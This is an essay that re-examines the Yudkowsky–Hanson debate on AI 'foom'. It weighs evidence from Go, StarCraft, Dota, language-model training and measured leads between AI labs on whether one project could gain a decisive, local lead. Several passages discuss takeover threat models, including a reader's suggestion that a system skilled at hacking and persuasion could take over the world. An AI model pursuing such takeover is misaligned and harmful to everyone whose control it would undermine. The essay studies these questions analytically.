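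The answer changes if Yudkowsky was more confident in his forecast. With a standard deviation of 0.4 for him and 1 for Hanson, the ratio falls to about 0.8, which slightly favors Hanson. Yudkowsky's best guess was still closer, but he gave less probability to results far from it. The comparison therefore depends on how much probability he gave, before 2016, to progress faster than he expected. His lost bets show that he thought such progress unlikely, but not how unlikely.

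In a later exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who funds work on AI risk, Yudkowsky distinguished the "sure-thing part" of his view from what might actually happen. He was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would foom, but left open that it might happen at a lower level. Someone who allows for a wide range of outcomes cannot give a high probability to any one of them, as Soares acknowledged in the 2022 thread. He said he was losing "a few Bayes points each day" to Christiano, whose narrower predictions about the next small step in AI kept coming true, but he did not think the losses were large. Christiano complained that nothing seemed able to contradict Soares's view "until the end of days", and said he would not find an objection from such a view persuasive without further argument.

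The remark about reality's extreme position also relies on placing the disagreement on a single scale. Progress in Go was faster than Yudkowsky expected, so on speed it was even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's was. But Yudkowsky had also expected self-improvement to be the main source of rapid gains, and Go programs improved rapidly without it. On how much rapid progress depends on self-improvement, they are evidence against his view.

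Yudkowsky later wrote that he could now imagine developers scaling a system to human ability or somewhat beyond without self-improvement, which he had once thought necessary for rapid gains. This made it more plausible to him that AI would spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom began. Such a period would give competitors time to catch up and the economy time to put AI to use, much as Hanson expected. An early success without self-improvement can therefore make fast progress more likely while making it less likely that one self-improving system will surprise an otherwise ordinary world.

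### Christiano's picture of gradual automation

In the thread, Christiano described improving AI as one of many jobs that people do. He expected AI to overtake people at different jobs at different times, and he saw no reason why this job should be among the earliest. He guessed, as a rough 50 percent confidence interval, that AI would be superhuman at between 15 and 60 percent of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research. He also expected machines to take over some parts of that research while people still added value in others, so progress would speed up over years. By the time AI did most AI research, it would already be doing extraordinary things elsewhere in the economy. Because its improvements to AI would resemble ordinary research, firms could learn from one another as they do now.

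He contrasted this with the picture he found in the writings of Yudkowsky and Soares. In that picture, an early AI can improve some parts of its own design but soon runs out of easy gains. Then a single innovation carries it past a critical point, after which its progress accelerates without human help. The world is still much like today's, and the AI's discoveries are so unlike human research that other laboratories cannot use them.

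In this second picture, the critical point is k = 1, where k is the number of further improvements that an AI can find and make as a result of each improvement. Yudkowsky's analogy of the nuclear pile has the same dividing line. Christiano objected that even very weak systems can have a k above 1, and that what matters is how long each round of improvement takes. If k is 1.5, each round brings one and a half times as many improvements as the one before, so after twelve rounds the number per round has grown about 130-fold. That growth takes three months and looks like a foom if each round lasts a week, but it takes twelve years, in full public view, if each round lasts a year.

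Another commenter added that a k above 1 is not enough for a foom. The returns from using intelligence to improve intelligence must also keep rising over the whole range that matters, and greater intelligence must keep producing greater power in the world. The commenter thought nobody had established either condition. Prediction accuracy, for example, tends to improve less and less as more effort goes into it.

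Christiano thought the evidence so far favored his view. Yudkowsky had often suggested that people are bad at programming relative to their general intelligence because they lack a "codic cortex", a part of the brain that would perceive code as directly as the visual cortex perceives shapes. An AI with one might become superhuman at programming, and so at improving itself, well before it was superhuman at much else. But Christiano observed that the AI systems that actually write code learned to program with much the same styles and tools as people, and seemed on course to reach human level at about the same time as AI in other fields.

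He offered several predictions that would count against him if they failed:

- When AI is doubling the pace of AI research, technically similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median was about $1 trillion.
- Large laboratories with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars will build the most powerful systems.
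- New ideas about how to use very large models will cut the computing needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2 or perhaps 10, rather than 100.
- The usefulness of AI will improve along fairly smooth trends, without odd behavior near a critical point.

Christiano gave a reasonable probability to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four years, but a very low probability to a takeoff that lasts weeks or that a small team brings about.

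Soares replied that his doubts about this picture did not rest mainly on self-improvement. Natural selection, by ordinary steps, had carried humans past some threshold that let them do far more than chimpanzees, and he expected that similar shocks could happen again. Another participant gave further reasons to expect thresholds. Scientific insight often comes suddenly, when many pieces fit together at once. Humans also developed astrophysics, economics and topology within a few decades or centuries, without a separate brain module for each, so an AI able to do one science might be able to do them all. This is a good argument that research ability will be broad when it comes, but a weaker argument that it will be local, because the people who built those fields shared their results. Hanson could therefore cite the same history in support of culture.

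A third objection came from a commenter who thought that an AI able to do research combining several fields might make AI something like 100 times as efficient. Christiano answered that AI would produce such advances slightly faster than people before it produced them radically faster. The commenter replied that language models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly as they grow, but that particular abilities can appear abruptly. The commenter thought the first model able to combine papers from two disciplines into something new might produce five or more useful ideas, when earlier models had produced none.

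Soares doubted that language models could get all the way to automatic programming, and said he would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could build a project as complex as Twitter by themselves. Coding models have since come much closer to this, which favors Christiano's view that their early and later skills lay on a continuum.

### How much AI researchers now use AI

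By 2026 AI companies were using AI heavily in their own research, so outsiders could begin to check these views. The programmer Willison (2026) discussed a chart of daily spending on AI per researcher, apparently at OpenAI. Spending was close to zero in February 2026 and reached about $50 by April and $150 by June. It stayed near that level into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guessed that the steep rise began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a single new model roughly quadrupled researchers' use of AI within weeks. Christiano expected smoother trends, but he was predicting how useful AI would be, and spending measures only how much of it researchers use. A modest improvement in a model can greatly increase its use if the model becomes good enough for work that people previously did themselves.

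The chart fits Christiano's account of how the automation of AI research begins. It shows people at a company that already does such research using more and more AI in their work, which is very different from the basement team in Yudkowsky's 2011 scenario. The chart is much less informative about how the process will end, because one would expect steeply rising use both partway through a gradual acceleration and shortly before a threshold of the kind Soares had in mind.

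Christiano's economic prediction would be a better test. He expected systems similar to those that doubled the pace of AI research to produce hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. If they produced only a small fraction of that when the pace doubled, AI research would be ahead of the rest of the economy, as Yudkowsky's theory made likely. Spending per researcher cannot settle this, because it does not measure how much faster the research goes.

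## Does learning without human games show that accumulated knowledge matters little?

Hanson held that a mind's capability comes mostly from content, meaning the knowledge and skill it has accumulated. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that people had collected over centuries, and it played better than the programs that used it. In MIRI's post, Yudkowsky concluded that such knowledge does little to prevent rapid gains in AI. He recalled saying that "our accumulated skills are crap" and thought AlphaGo Zero's results confirmed this.

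AlphaGo Zero's learning without human games shows that accumulated human knowledge matters little in Go, but not that content in general matters little. Before it practiced, AlphaGo Zero had its full architecture but played at random. What it then learned from its practice games also counts as content in Hanson's terms. So in Go, a good architecture can produce its own content within days.

Human Go knowledge also had some value. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had worked out, though it later played its own variants more often. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, had also reached a superhuman level.

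### Hanson's case for content

Hanson took much of his view from Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules and that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He reasoned that a system learns faster the more it knows, so someone has to supply a large stock of knowledge first (pages 226 and 497 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume). Cyc, the hand-built database about which Hanson's prediction failed, followed this reasoning.

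He also compared minds to cities. Someone could build a new city in the desert with better roads and subways than New York's, but few people would move there, because New York's value lies mostly in the millions of different things people do there (page 446). A mind likewise needs a great many facts, routines and strategies. An AI in a basement that had to rediscover them all would stay far behind the rest of the world unless it had an almost inconceivable advantage in learning (page 443).

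Yudkowsky thought intelligence consists mostly in the ability to learn, and he guessed in 2011 that about ten more major insights would be enough to build it (page 445). But he still expected an AI to need some teaching and data. He wrote that a well-designed mind would need less data than a person, and that a few programmer-teachers, followed by "a huge pool of e-data", would suffice (pages 402 and 403). Both men therefore expected AI to draw on human knowledge, but they disagreed about how long that would take and whether a single project could do it alone.

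In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson proposed measuring the importance of architecture by building many versions of a system, varying the architecture and the amount of work that goes into filling it in, and comparing their performance. A better architecture that improved performance by 10 percent would be worth having but would not put one team far ahead, while a hundredfold improvement could suddenly put the team that found it far ahead of everyone else.

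DeepMind's comparison of four network layouts was a small experiment of this kind. Each of the two changes it tested gave enough of an advantage to win about 97 percent of games, so architecture matters a great deal in Go. Hanson granted in his 2017 reply that architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool. He expected it to matter much less in systems that combine many tools to do many jobs, and an experiment on Go networks cannot test that.

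### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main example of a powerful architecture was the human brain. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human DNA and have almost the same brain areas, though some are smaller. They have some skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but their different knowledge gives them no advantage in any science (pages 447 and 448). Yudkowsky inferred that a small change in architecture had made an enormous difference, and that another such change could do the same for an AI.

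Hanson replied that the change mattered because it let humans accumulate culture. Once people could copy one another well enough, each generation started from what the last one knew. He argued that if someone improved the brains of a group of people and left them isolated in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has much more to build on (page 449). He also pointed out that whatever first set humans apart raised the rate at which their population could grow without immediately letting them support a larger one, as one would expect of a better way to spread innovations (page 497).

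By 2019 Hanson thought the research on human origins supported his view. He told AI Impacts that a person without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. Cultural learning requires watching someone, mapping their movements onto one's own body, and having the motor control to repeat them. Humans may have needed only modest improvements in these abilities to pass a threshold. He said evidence of a major architectural difference between human and other primate brains would change his mind.

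In the LessWrong comments on MIRI's post, Peter McCluskey cited *The Secret of Our Success*, a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. According to McCluskey, the book reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of tests resembling IQ tests, and better only at social learning. Adult humans do better than chimpanzees on many parts, but not all. McCluskey asked why, if humans have much better general intelligence, it is so hard to see at age three.

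One possible answer is that human brains mature slowly. A three-year-old's brain has years of development ahead, so a tie at that age doesn't mean the adult brains would be equally capable without culture. Adults have both a mature brain and decades of culture, and the tests cannot separate their effects.

Henrich's accounts of lost explorers are better evidence, because they concern adults. European expeditions starved in places where local people had lived for generations. Although the explorers had fully developed human brains, they could not work out how to find and prepare the local food before they died. General intelligence was a poor substitute for inherited knowledge when experiments were slow and mistakes were fatal.

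Yudkowsky accepted that culture might explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. His 2013 essay in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume considers whether the ability to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain that an AI could not repeat (pages 618 to 624). He was willing to believe that humans had crossed a threshold, but doubted that they were 99 percent of the way across it rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent. People must teach each skill again to every newcomer, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill from one machine to another. That ability might improve on human culture as much as human culture improved on that of chimpanzees.

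AlphaGo Zero supports part of this reply. It accumulated more knowledge of Go than any human society had, without a society of its own, and DeepMind could copy the result to any suitable machine. But Hanson had already argued that such advantages of computers are available to every competing AI team, so they do not put one team ahead of the others (page 494).

### Go as a closed system

A Go program can learn everything it needs by playing against itself, since the rules contain all the facts there are. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in MIRI's post and replied that people had still taken centuries to learn the game. Anyone who went on regarding content as a barrier, he wrote, might have to adopt a new assumption. He called it "world-wrecking", because the world ends if the assumption is false. It has three parts:

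1. The world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that thinks fast enough to overtake centuries of human learning in three days.
2. People have learned these facts over centuries by accumulating culture, although they learn slowly even in a game like Go, where they have all the facts they need.
3. AIs cannot absorb this knowledge quickly by means of a good architecture, although people use theirs to learn it from one another.

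Hanson's position doesn't require all three claims. He expected machines to take over much of what people know, so he doesn't need the third. Growth stays shared if collecting, checking and extending knowledge takes a long time and many contributors. By tying Hanson to all three claims, Yudkowsky made Hanson's position look weaker than it was.

The first part can be made exact. Suppose that a fraction w of the time in a research project goes to waiting for experiments, and the rest to thinking. If an AI thinks k times as fast as people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

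1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If w is 20 percent, an AI that thinks a million times as fast finishes the project only five times as fast. If w is 0.1 percent, it finishes about a thousand times as fast. For AlphaGo Zero, w was practically zero because the experiments were simulated games. To test the assumption, researchers would measure w in many fields and check whether it stays high once thinking becomes much faster.

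Yudkowsky discussed this limit in 2013 (pages 629 to 631). He accepted that particle physics and astronomy depend on slow, expensive instruments, which run day and night. Most other laboratories close overnight, and he inferred from this that their work is limited more by researchers' thinking than by equipment. That may be true today, but a laboratory with w at 20 percent would also have reason to close overnight, and it could still speed up no more than fivefold. He also granted that the delay in building better instruments might slow an intelligence explosion.

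Yudkowsky also expected a better mind to need fewer experiments. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, people study a message that reaches them at one bit per second. After about five hours they notice that it has almost begun to repeat itself, and they use the small differences to work out what kind of picture it might be. He made a bolder claim in the same story, that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame of a falling apple. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* investigates that claim.

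Three frames contain very little information about gravity. They give three heights, and the school formula for a falling body is

h = h₀ + v·t − ½·g·t²

The formula has three unknowns: the starting height h₀, the starting upward speed v and the strength of gravity g. It fits any three heights exactly, so the frames cannot show whether even this simple formula is right, let alone distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would think of the theory. To rely on it, the AI would need measurements that rule out the alternatives.

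Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that predicting a protein's shape might be a purely cognitive problem that a sufficiently capable mind could solve without new experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this for many proteins in 2020, often about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century and shared in a public database. Yudkowsky was right that existing data could be enough, but that data was shared content, and without it DeepMind would have had little to train the network on.

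Some facts cannot be deduced. A commenter on MIRI's post observed that people who haven't been to China get most of what they know about it from other people. A general AI would be in the same position, whereas a Go program has complete information about its game.

Another commenter compared how many games people and the program had needed. Someone who plays two games a day for sixty years plays about 44,000. If there have been 120 million serious players, humanity has played about 5 trillion games, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero did in its three-day run. Others objected that the number of games played is a poor measure of human learning, since strong players also solve set problems and discuss games.

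The same figures look different when AlphaGo Zero is compared with one person. It played over a hundred times as many games as a serious player does in a lifetime. Such a player has teachers, books and a general ability to learn, and the comparison doesn't show how much each of these reduces the number of games needed. But it does show that AlphaGo Zero learned quickly but inefficiently. It made up for its lack of inherited knowledge with a huge amount of practice, which required only computing time.

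### StarCraft and Dota

Two later systems, one for StarCraft II and one for Dota 2, faced conditions somewhat closer to the real world than Go's, since players act in real time, see only part of the map and must plan over thousands of steps. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the 2023 review of the old predictions, counts both systems slightly in Hanson's favor on the grounds that neither could learn without starting from human data, but that is true only of the StarCraft system.

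DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar (2019), first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded human games. This imitator was better than about 84 percent of ranked players. DeepMind trained it further in a league of programs that played one another, and the final version ranked above 99.8 percent of players. During this second stage, DeepMind still penalized the program for straying too far from the imitator's choices, and often rewarded it for following the opening strategies of particular human games. Versions trained without human data were much weaker. A program that acts at random in StarCraft almost never finds a strategy that pays off only several minutes later, so it has little success to learn from.

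OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a different method, in which its Dota system, OpenAI Five, started from random weights and learned by self-play, without human games. It played about 80 percent of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. Over ten months it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, team OG, two games to none.

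OpenAI's engineers supplied knowledge in other ways. They gave the program small rewards for things good players know are useful, such as earning gold, killing opponents and destroying towers, so it did not have to learn from wins and losses alone. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including which items to buy, and limited the matches to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

OpenAI Five is therefore evidence for Yudkowsky's view beyond Go, since it reached the top of a game with hidden information without studying how people play. It is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero because its designers used their understanding of Dota to set intermediate goals for it. AlphaStar got similar help from human games. In both cases, human knowledge mattered most at the beginning, when a program has yet to find anything that works. Both systems also had a simulator, so neither shows what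 happens when practice is slow.

### What language models take from human text

Language models are far more general than any of these game programs, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The 2023 review concludes that this probably counts in Hanson's favor, if language models matter more than AlphaGo Zero for the future of general AI. It also notes that developers put great effort into choosing the right mixture of text. Google's PaLM 2 paper credits 18 people for the section on data, more than for the section on architecture.

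The architecture of these language models supports Yudkowsky's view. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post that much of what it said about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. They used a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing, and they outperformed many specialized programs. Hanson had expected broad ability to require a complicated combination of many tools, but one network trained to predict text could translate, summarize and write code.

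Language models also bear directly on the third part of the "world-wrecking" assumption. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, in less than two months. A person who read for sixteen hours a day would need roughly 100,000 years to get through as much. AIs can clearly absorb written human knowledge quickly by means of a general architecture, so the third part is false for anything that people have written down. (Skills that nobody has put into words, such as how to calm a particular crying baby, are another matter.)

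Yudkowsky had this in mind when he wrote of a huge pool of e-data. But he also expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person, and language models need vastly more. A child learns to speak fluently from perhaps a hundred million words or fewer. Like AlphaGo Zero, language models learn quickly but need a lot of data, so a large stock of human content is more useful to them.

### Reasoning without human examples

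In 2025, two projects tried to apply AlphaGo Zero's method to language models by training them to reason without human examples of reasoning. Both gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check.

DeepSeek made the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and a simple program gave each answer a reward r according to whether the final result was right and in the required format. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the others in its group:

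A = (r − average of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This training raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The model also began to write longer solutions and check its own work, without being shown how during this training.

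The formula also explains why the model could not have started from nothing. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. A network with random weights would produce gibberish, so it would keep getting every answer wrong and never improve. DeepSeek's base model could already solve some of the problems because it had learned mathematics from human text. People had also written the problems and their answers. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence both that a model can greatly improve its reasoning without human demonstrations and that human content got this model to the point where it could begin.

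Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published a few months later, also removed the human-written problems. A single model invents programming tasks and solves them, starting from one program that returns its input. The model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer checks the answers by running the code. The model gets the most reward for inventing tasks that it can solve only occasionally, and none for tasks that it always or never solves, so the tasks get harder as it improves.

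Zhao and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had trained on human text and code. Their best model, which had 7 billion weights, did slightly better on average in mathematics and programming than similar models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-selected problems. It gained 15.2 percentage points in mathematics, although it had practiced only on code. This transfer from one field to another, which AlphaGo Zero could not show, favors Yudkowsky's view that a good way of learning will carry over between domains.

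However, larger starting models gained much more. Average gains were 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The larger models had learned more from human text before self-play began. Lenat and Hanson would have expected this result if knowing more helps a system learn faster, although larger networks may also simply be better learners.

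David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will come to learn mainly from its own experience, and that human data cannot take it beyond what people already understand. Their leading example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It generated 100 million formal proofs by practicing with a program that checks proofs, but it started with about 100,000 that people had written, about 0.1% of the total.

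Silver and Sutton expected the same approach to work outside mathematics, with rewards that come from measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. One of their examples is an AI that follows someone's sleep, exercise and diet over many months and adjusts its advice to the results. Such a system could do without human advice on health, but it would still have to wait for those results. Running it for millions of people at once would give it more data each night, but the effects of a diet would not appear any sooner. Unless it could simulate the human body as accurately as AlphaGo Zero simulated a Go board, it would learn about long-term health only roughly as fast as the effects appeared in real people.

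## Does one laboratory's lead in Go show that a small team could outrun the world?

Even if an AI needed little human knowledge, a local takeoff would require one project to get far ahead of the others and stay there. Yudkowsky took DeepMind's success in Go as a sign that this can happen. In MIRI's post, he understood Hanson to expect that adapting AI to any new domain takes components from many companies, which would keep a single laboratory from getting far ahead. But a paper with 17 authors, all at DeepMind, described a Go program that was by far the strongest in the world and had a simpler design than its predecessor.

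Hanson had already answered this argument in March 2016, when Yudkowsky first made it about AlphaGo.

### Firms, nations and lumpy progress

Hanson began with ordinary firms, where a small team can work in secret, share little with competitors and still greatly improve one product. Such progress is often lumpy, meaning a few large innovations account for much of it. But Hanson thought that big lumps are rare even in single products. Most of the value comes from many small improvements, most of which come from the practical details of making and using things. Targeted research contributes less, and abstract theory contributes only a small fraction.

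A nation combines the work of many such teams. A firm can do well with a secretive team, but a large nation that shut out foreign ideas would hurt itself badly. Any one innovation also matters much less to a nation than to a product, so nations grow far more steadily than firms.

Simple statistics explain part of this. Suppose a nation makes n equally valuable products, and the yearly improvement in each varies independently with a standard deviation of s. The standard deviation of the nation's average improvement is then

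s / √n

If s is 30 percentage points and there are 10,000 products, the national average varies by only 0.3 points. The formula stops working if one innovation improves thousands of products at once, as electric motors did. A local takeoff needs a very large and very general innovation that one team can keep to itself.

Hanson saw the same patterns in software. Large teams build broadly capable software such as operating systems, mostly with tools they share with other developers, and no single innovation changes the whole very much. AGI would have to do almost every mental task that matters to an economy, so its scope is closer to a nation's than to a firm's. A Go program has the scope of an ordinary software product. Hanson concluded that even if a small team made a large leap in Go, that would not clearly be unusual for software. People who expect a local takeoff must believe that the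 software behind the first AGI will break these patterns, perhaps because it will depend more on mathematics and basic theory.

One of Hanson's readers objected that an agent might be able to take over the world without being able to manufacture anything, so a nation's range of skills may be the wrong standard. This objection is reasonable, since a system that excelled only at hacking and persuasion could do enormous harm. Another reader suggested that once many narrow AI tools are widely available, one ambitious team might be the first to combine them into something general. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied by asking why that team would be much further ahead than others doing the same thing.

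### The evidence Hanson asked for

Hanson also wanted someone to build a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, which he said could change his mind. It would cover their scope, cost and value, the size of the teams and how much the teams shared. If some group of AI programs turned out to be much more general and lumpy than other software, the data could be used to estimate the chance that one small team would end up with a large share of AGI's power. He thought that chance was above zero but had received too much attention for its importance.

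Nobody appears to have built this dataset. The closest is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). By its last major update in 2020, it had found ten events that each advanced some measure of technology by more than a century's worth of earlier progress, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Very large jumps do occur, then, but the investigation only collects jumps, from all kinds of technology, so it cannot show how common they are among software projects or whether the teams responsible kept their lead.

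One reader of Hanson's reply offered figures from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. A program beat the best human Arimaa players in 2015, after gaining roughly 400 Elo points in the preceding year. A couple of changes were worth about 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were worth less. Progress in Go came in larger steps, since each of the two changes to the network's layout that DeepMind tested was worth about 600 points. Two board games are too few to settle anything about software in general.

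In 2018 Hanson proposed an easier test. Larger research advances should attract more citations, and in most fields citations are distributed between major and minor papers in much the same way. If AI progress is unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of AI citations. One objection was that companies keep some of their most important work secret, so citations would miss it. Another was that a self-improving AI would pass a threshold, and research before that threshold need not look unusual. The second objection is logically sound, but it means that no evidence from before the threshold, including AlphaGo Zero, could count for or against the theory.

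### How long DeepMind's lead lasted

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method in October 2017 but did not release the program. Within a week Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, put the code for his own version, Leela Zero, online. He estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked volunteers to run training games on their home computers. Facebook and David Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, followed with programs of their own. (Wu had also written the winning Arimaa program.)

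| Program | Built by | Released | Computing for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Pascutto and volunteers | October 2017, untrained | Volunteers' computers, often more than 500 at a time | Third place in a computer Go tournament in April 2018 |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | May 2018 | About 2,000 graphics processors for roughly two weeks | 20–0 against top professionals |
| KataGo | Wu | February 2019 | Fewer than 30 graphics processors for 19 days | Stronger than ELF OpenGo's final network |

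PhoenixGo, which engineers at the Chinese company Tencent had built from the AlphaGo Zero paper, won that April tournament. Facebook's researchers judged ELF OpenGo roughly comparable to the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. They could not check this with a match because DeepMind kept its program private.

DeepMind's lead over Facebook was at least a year, since it had sent the paper to *Nature* in April 2017. The lead looks shorter, between six and seven months, when measured from the paper's publication.

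Yudkowsky had suggested two reasons why others might be unable to build an AlphaGo Zero: Google's TPUs, which were not generally available, and DeepMind's expertise in making existing ideas work. Neither held others back for long. Facebook used graphics processors that any company could buy, although 2,000 of them were expensive. Wu then cut the computation needed about fiftyfold, partly through general improvements and partly by building in some knowledge specific to Go. As for expertise, one programmer could write a working version in days once he had the paper.

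All these followers worked from DeepMind's published method. If DeepMind had published nothing, its lead would have lasted longer, but probably not indefinitely, because secrecy would have protected its engineering much better than its central idea. In May 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber of University College London published nearly the same idea under the name "expert iteration" and used it to train a strong program for the board game Hex. Yudkowsky himself noted that AlphaGo Zero's training resembled Christiano's capability amplification scheme.

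Few companies had a reason to compete at Go. A program that could do profitable work would attract more rivals, but its owner would have more reason to keep the method secret. One of Hanson's readers imagined an AlphaGo that designed houses. Customers would not pay much more for it than it would cost them to build their own program, so an inventor does not become dominant if others can reproduce the program cheaply.

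A lead of about a year in one game is therefore weak evidence for a local takeoff. Hanson's account of firms and Yudkowsky's theory both make such a lead likely, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A lead that lasted after rivals knew the method, or that extended to many kinds of work at once, would have been much less likely on Hanson's view.

### Whether improvements stay inside one project

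In 2008 Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay where they arose, because AI programs had such different designs. He thought that even a shared design would not be enough to let improvements spread. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts his argument that two AIs that learned about apples separately would form different concepts, and that their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language" (page 278 of the debate volume). He also expected sharing to get harder as AIs became more sophisticated, and doubted that they would overcome this before takeoff (page 280).

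Hanson thought the variety of AI designs showed that the technology was immature. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes, but most technologies converge on a few standard forms as people learn what works (pages 339 and 340). He expected commercial AI to converge too, because companies have good reasons to match standards and share sources. By 2011 Yudkowsky had granted that chess programs benefited from shared techniques, but he kept his general view (page 663).

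AI did converge, in that almost all leading systems are now neural networks and most use one design, the transformer. An improvement to transformers can therefore help with text, speech and images. The 2023 review counts this clearly in Hanson's favor. It also notes that developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can even average the weights of two image generators derived from the same network and get a working combination of both. Go developers also borrowed from others. DeepMind took residual networks from image recognition, and Leela Zero's volunteers added games played by Facebook's network to their training data.

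In all these cases people did the sharing, whereas Yudkowsky was thinking of AIs that rewrite their own code. Such an AI might depart from the common standard. But he had offered the incompatible designs of 2008 as a reason to expect incompatible designs later, and the evidence is against him on that narrower point.

Companies may not share a discovery even when sharing is easy. Standard designs make a discovery more useful to any rival that learns of it, which gives the discoverer another reason to keep it secret. They also make the discovery easier to steal and easier for a departing employee to rebuild elsewhere. Whether gains stay local therefore depends less on the technical barriers that Yudkowsky described than on how well companies keep secrets.

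The cost of computing has also changed the question. Yudkowsky estimated in the debate that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996 (page 257). According to the review, the computing used in AI training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a 65,000-fold increase. A small team with little money could not keep up, but a local takeoff requires only a single project, which could be large. Christiano has said that people are now mostly asking whether a $10 trillion company could explode into a $300 trillion one, which he considers a very different question from whether nine people could take over the world.

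### How far behind the followers are

OpenAI had the clearest early lead in language models with GPT-3, which it released in 2020. About a year later, in a comment on MIRI's post, Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 had been "about a year or two ahead of everyone else", though he allowed that an unpublished system might have surpassed it sooner. This was one informed reader's impression, but it suggests that OpenAI's lead was at least as long as DeepMind's in Go. GPT-3 was also a much more general kind of system, so its lead is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

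Later leads are easier to measure. The time that open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed models shows how soon an ability is out of its inventor's control. The research group Epoch AI measures this lag on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) covers only computer security. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses another general index and measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score.

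| Estimate | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, computer security | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Among other major releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days.

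The size of the measured lead depends on the test. On a different index, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot's model scored 55 at its launch in October, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. But developers can tune models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. General indexes may therefore make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

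The gap between the leading company and its nearest rival matters even more for locality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. No company had a lead comparable to DeepMind's in Go.

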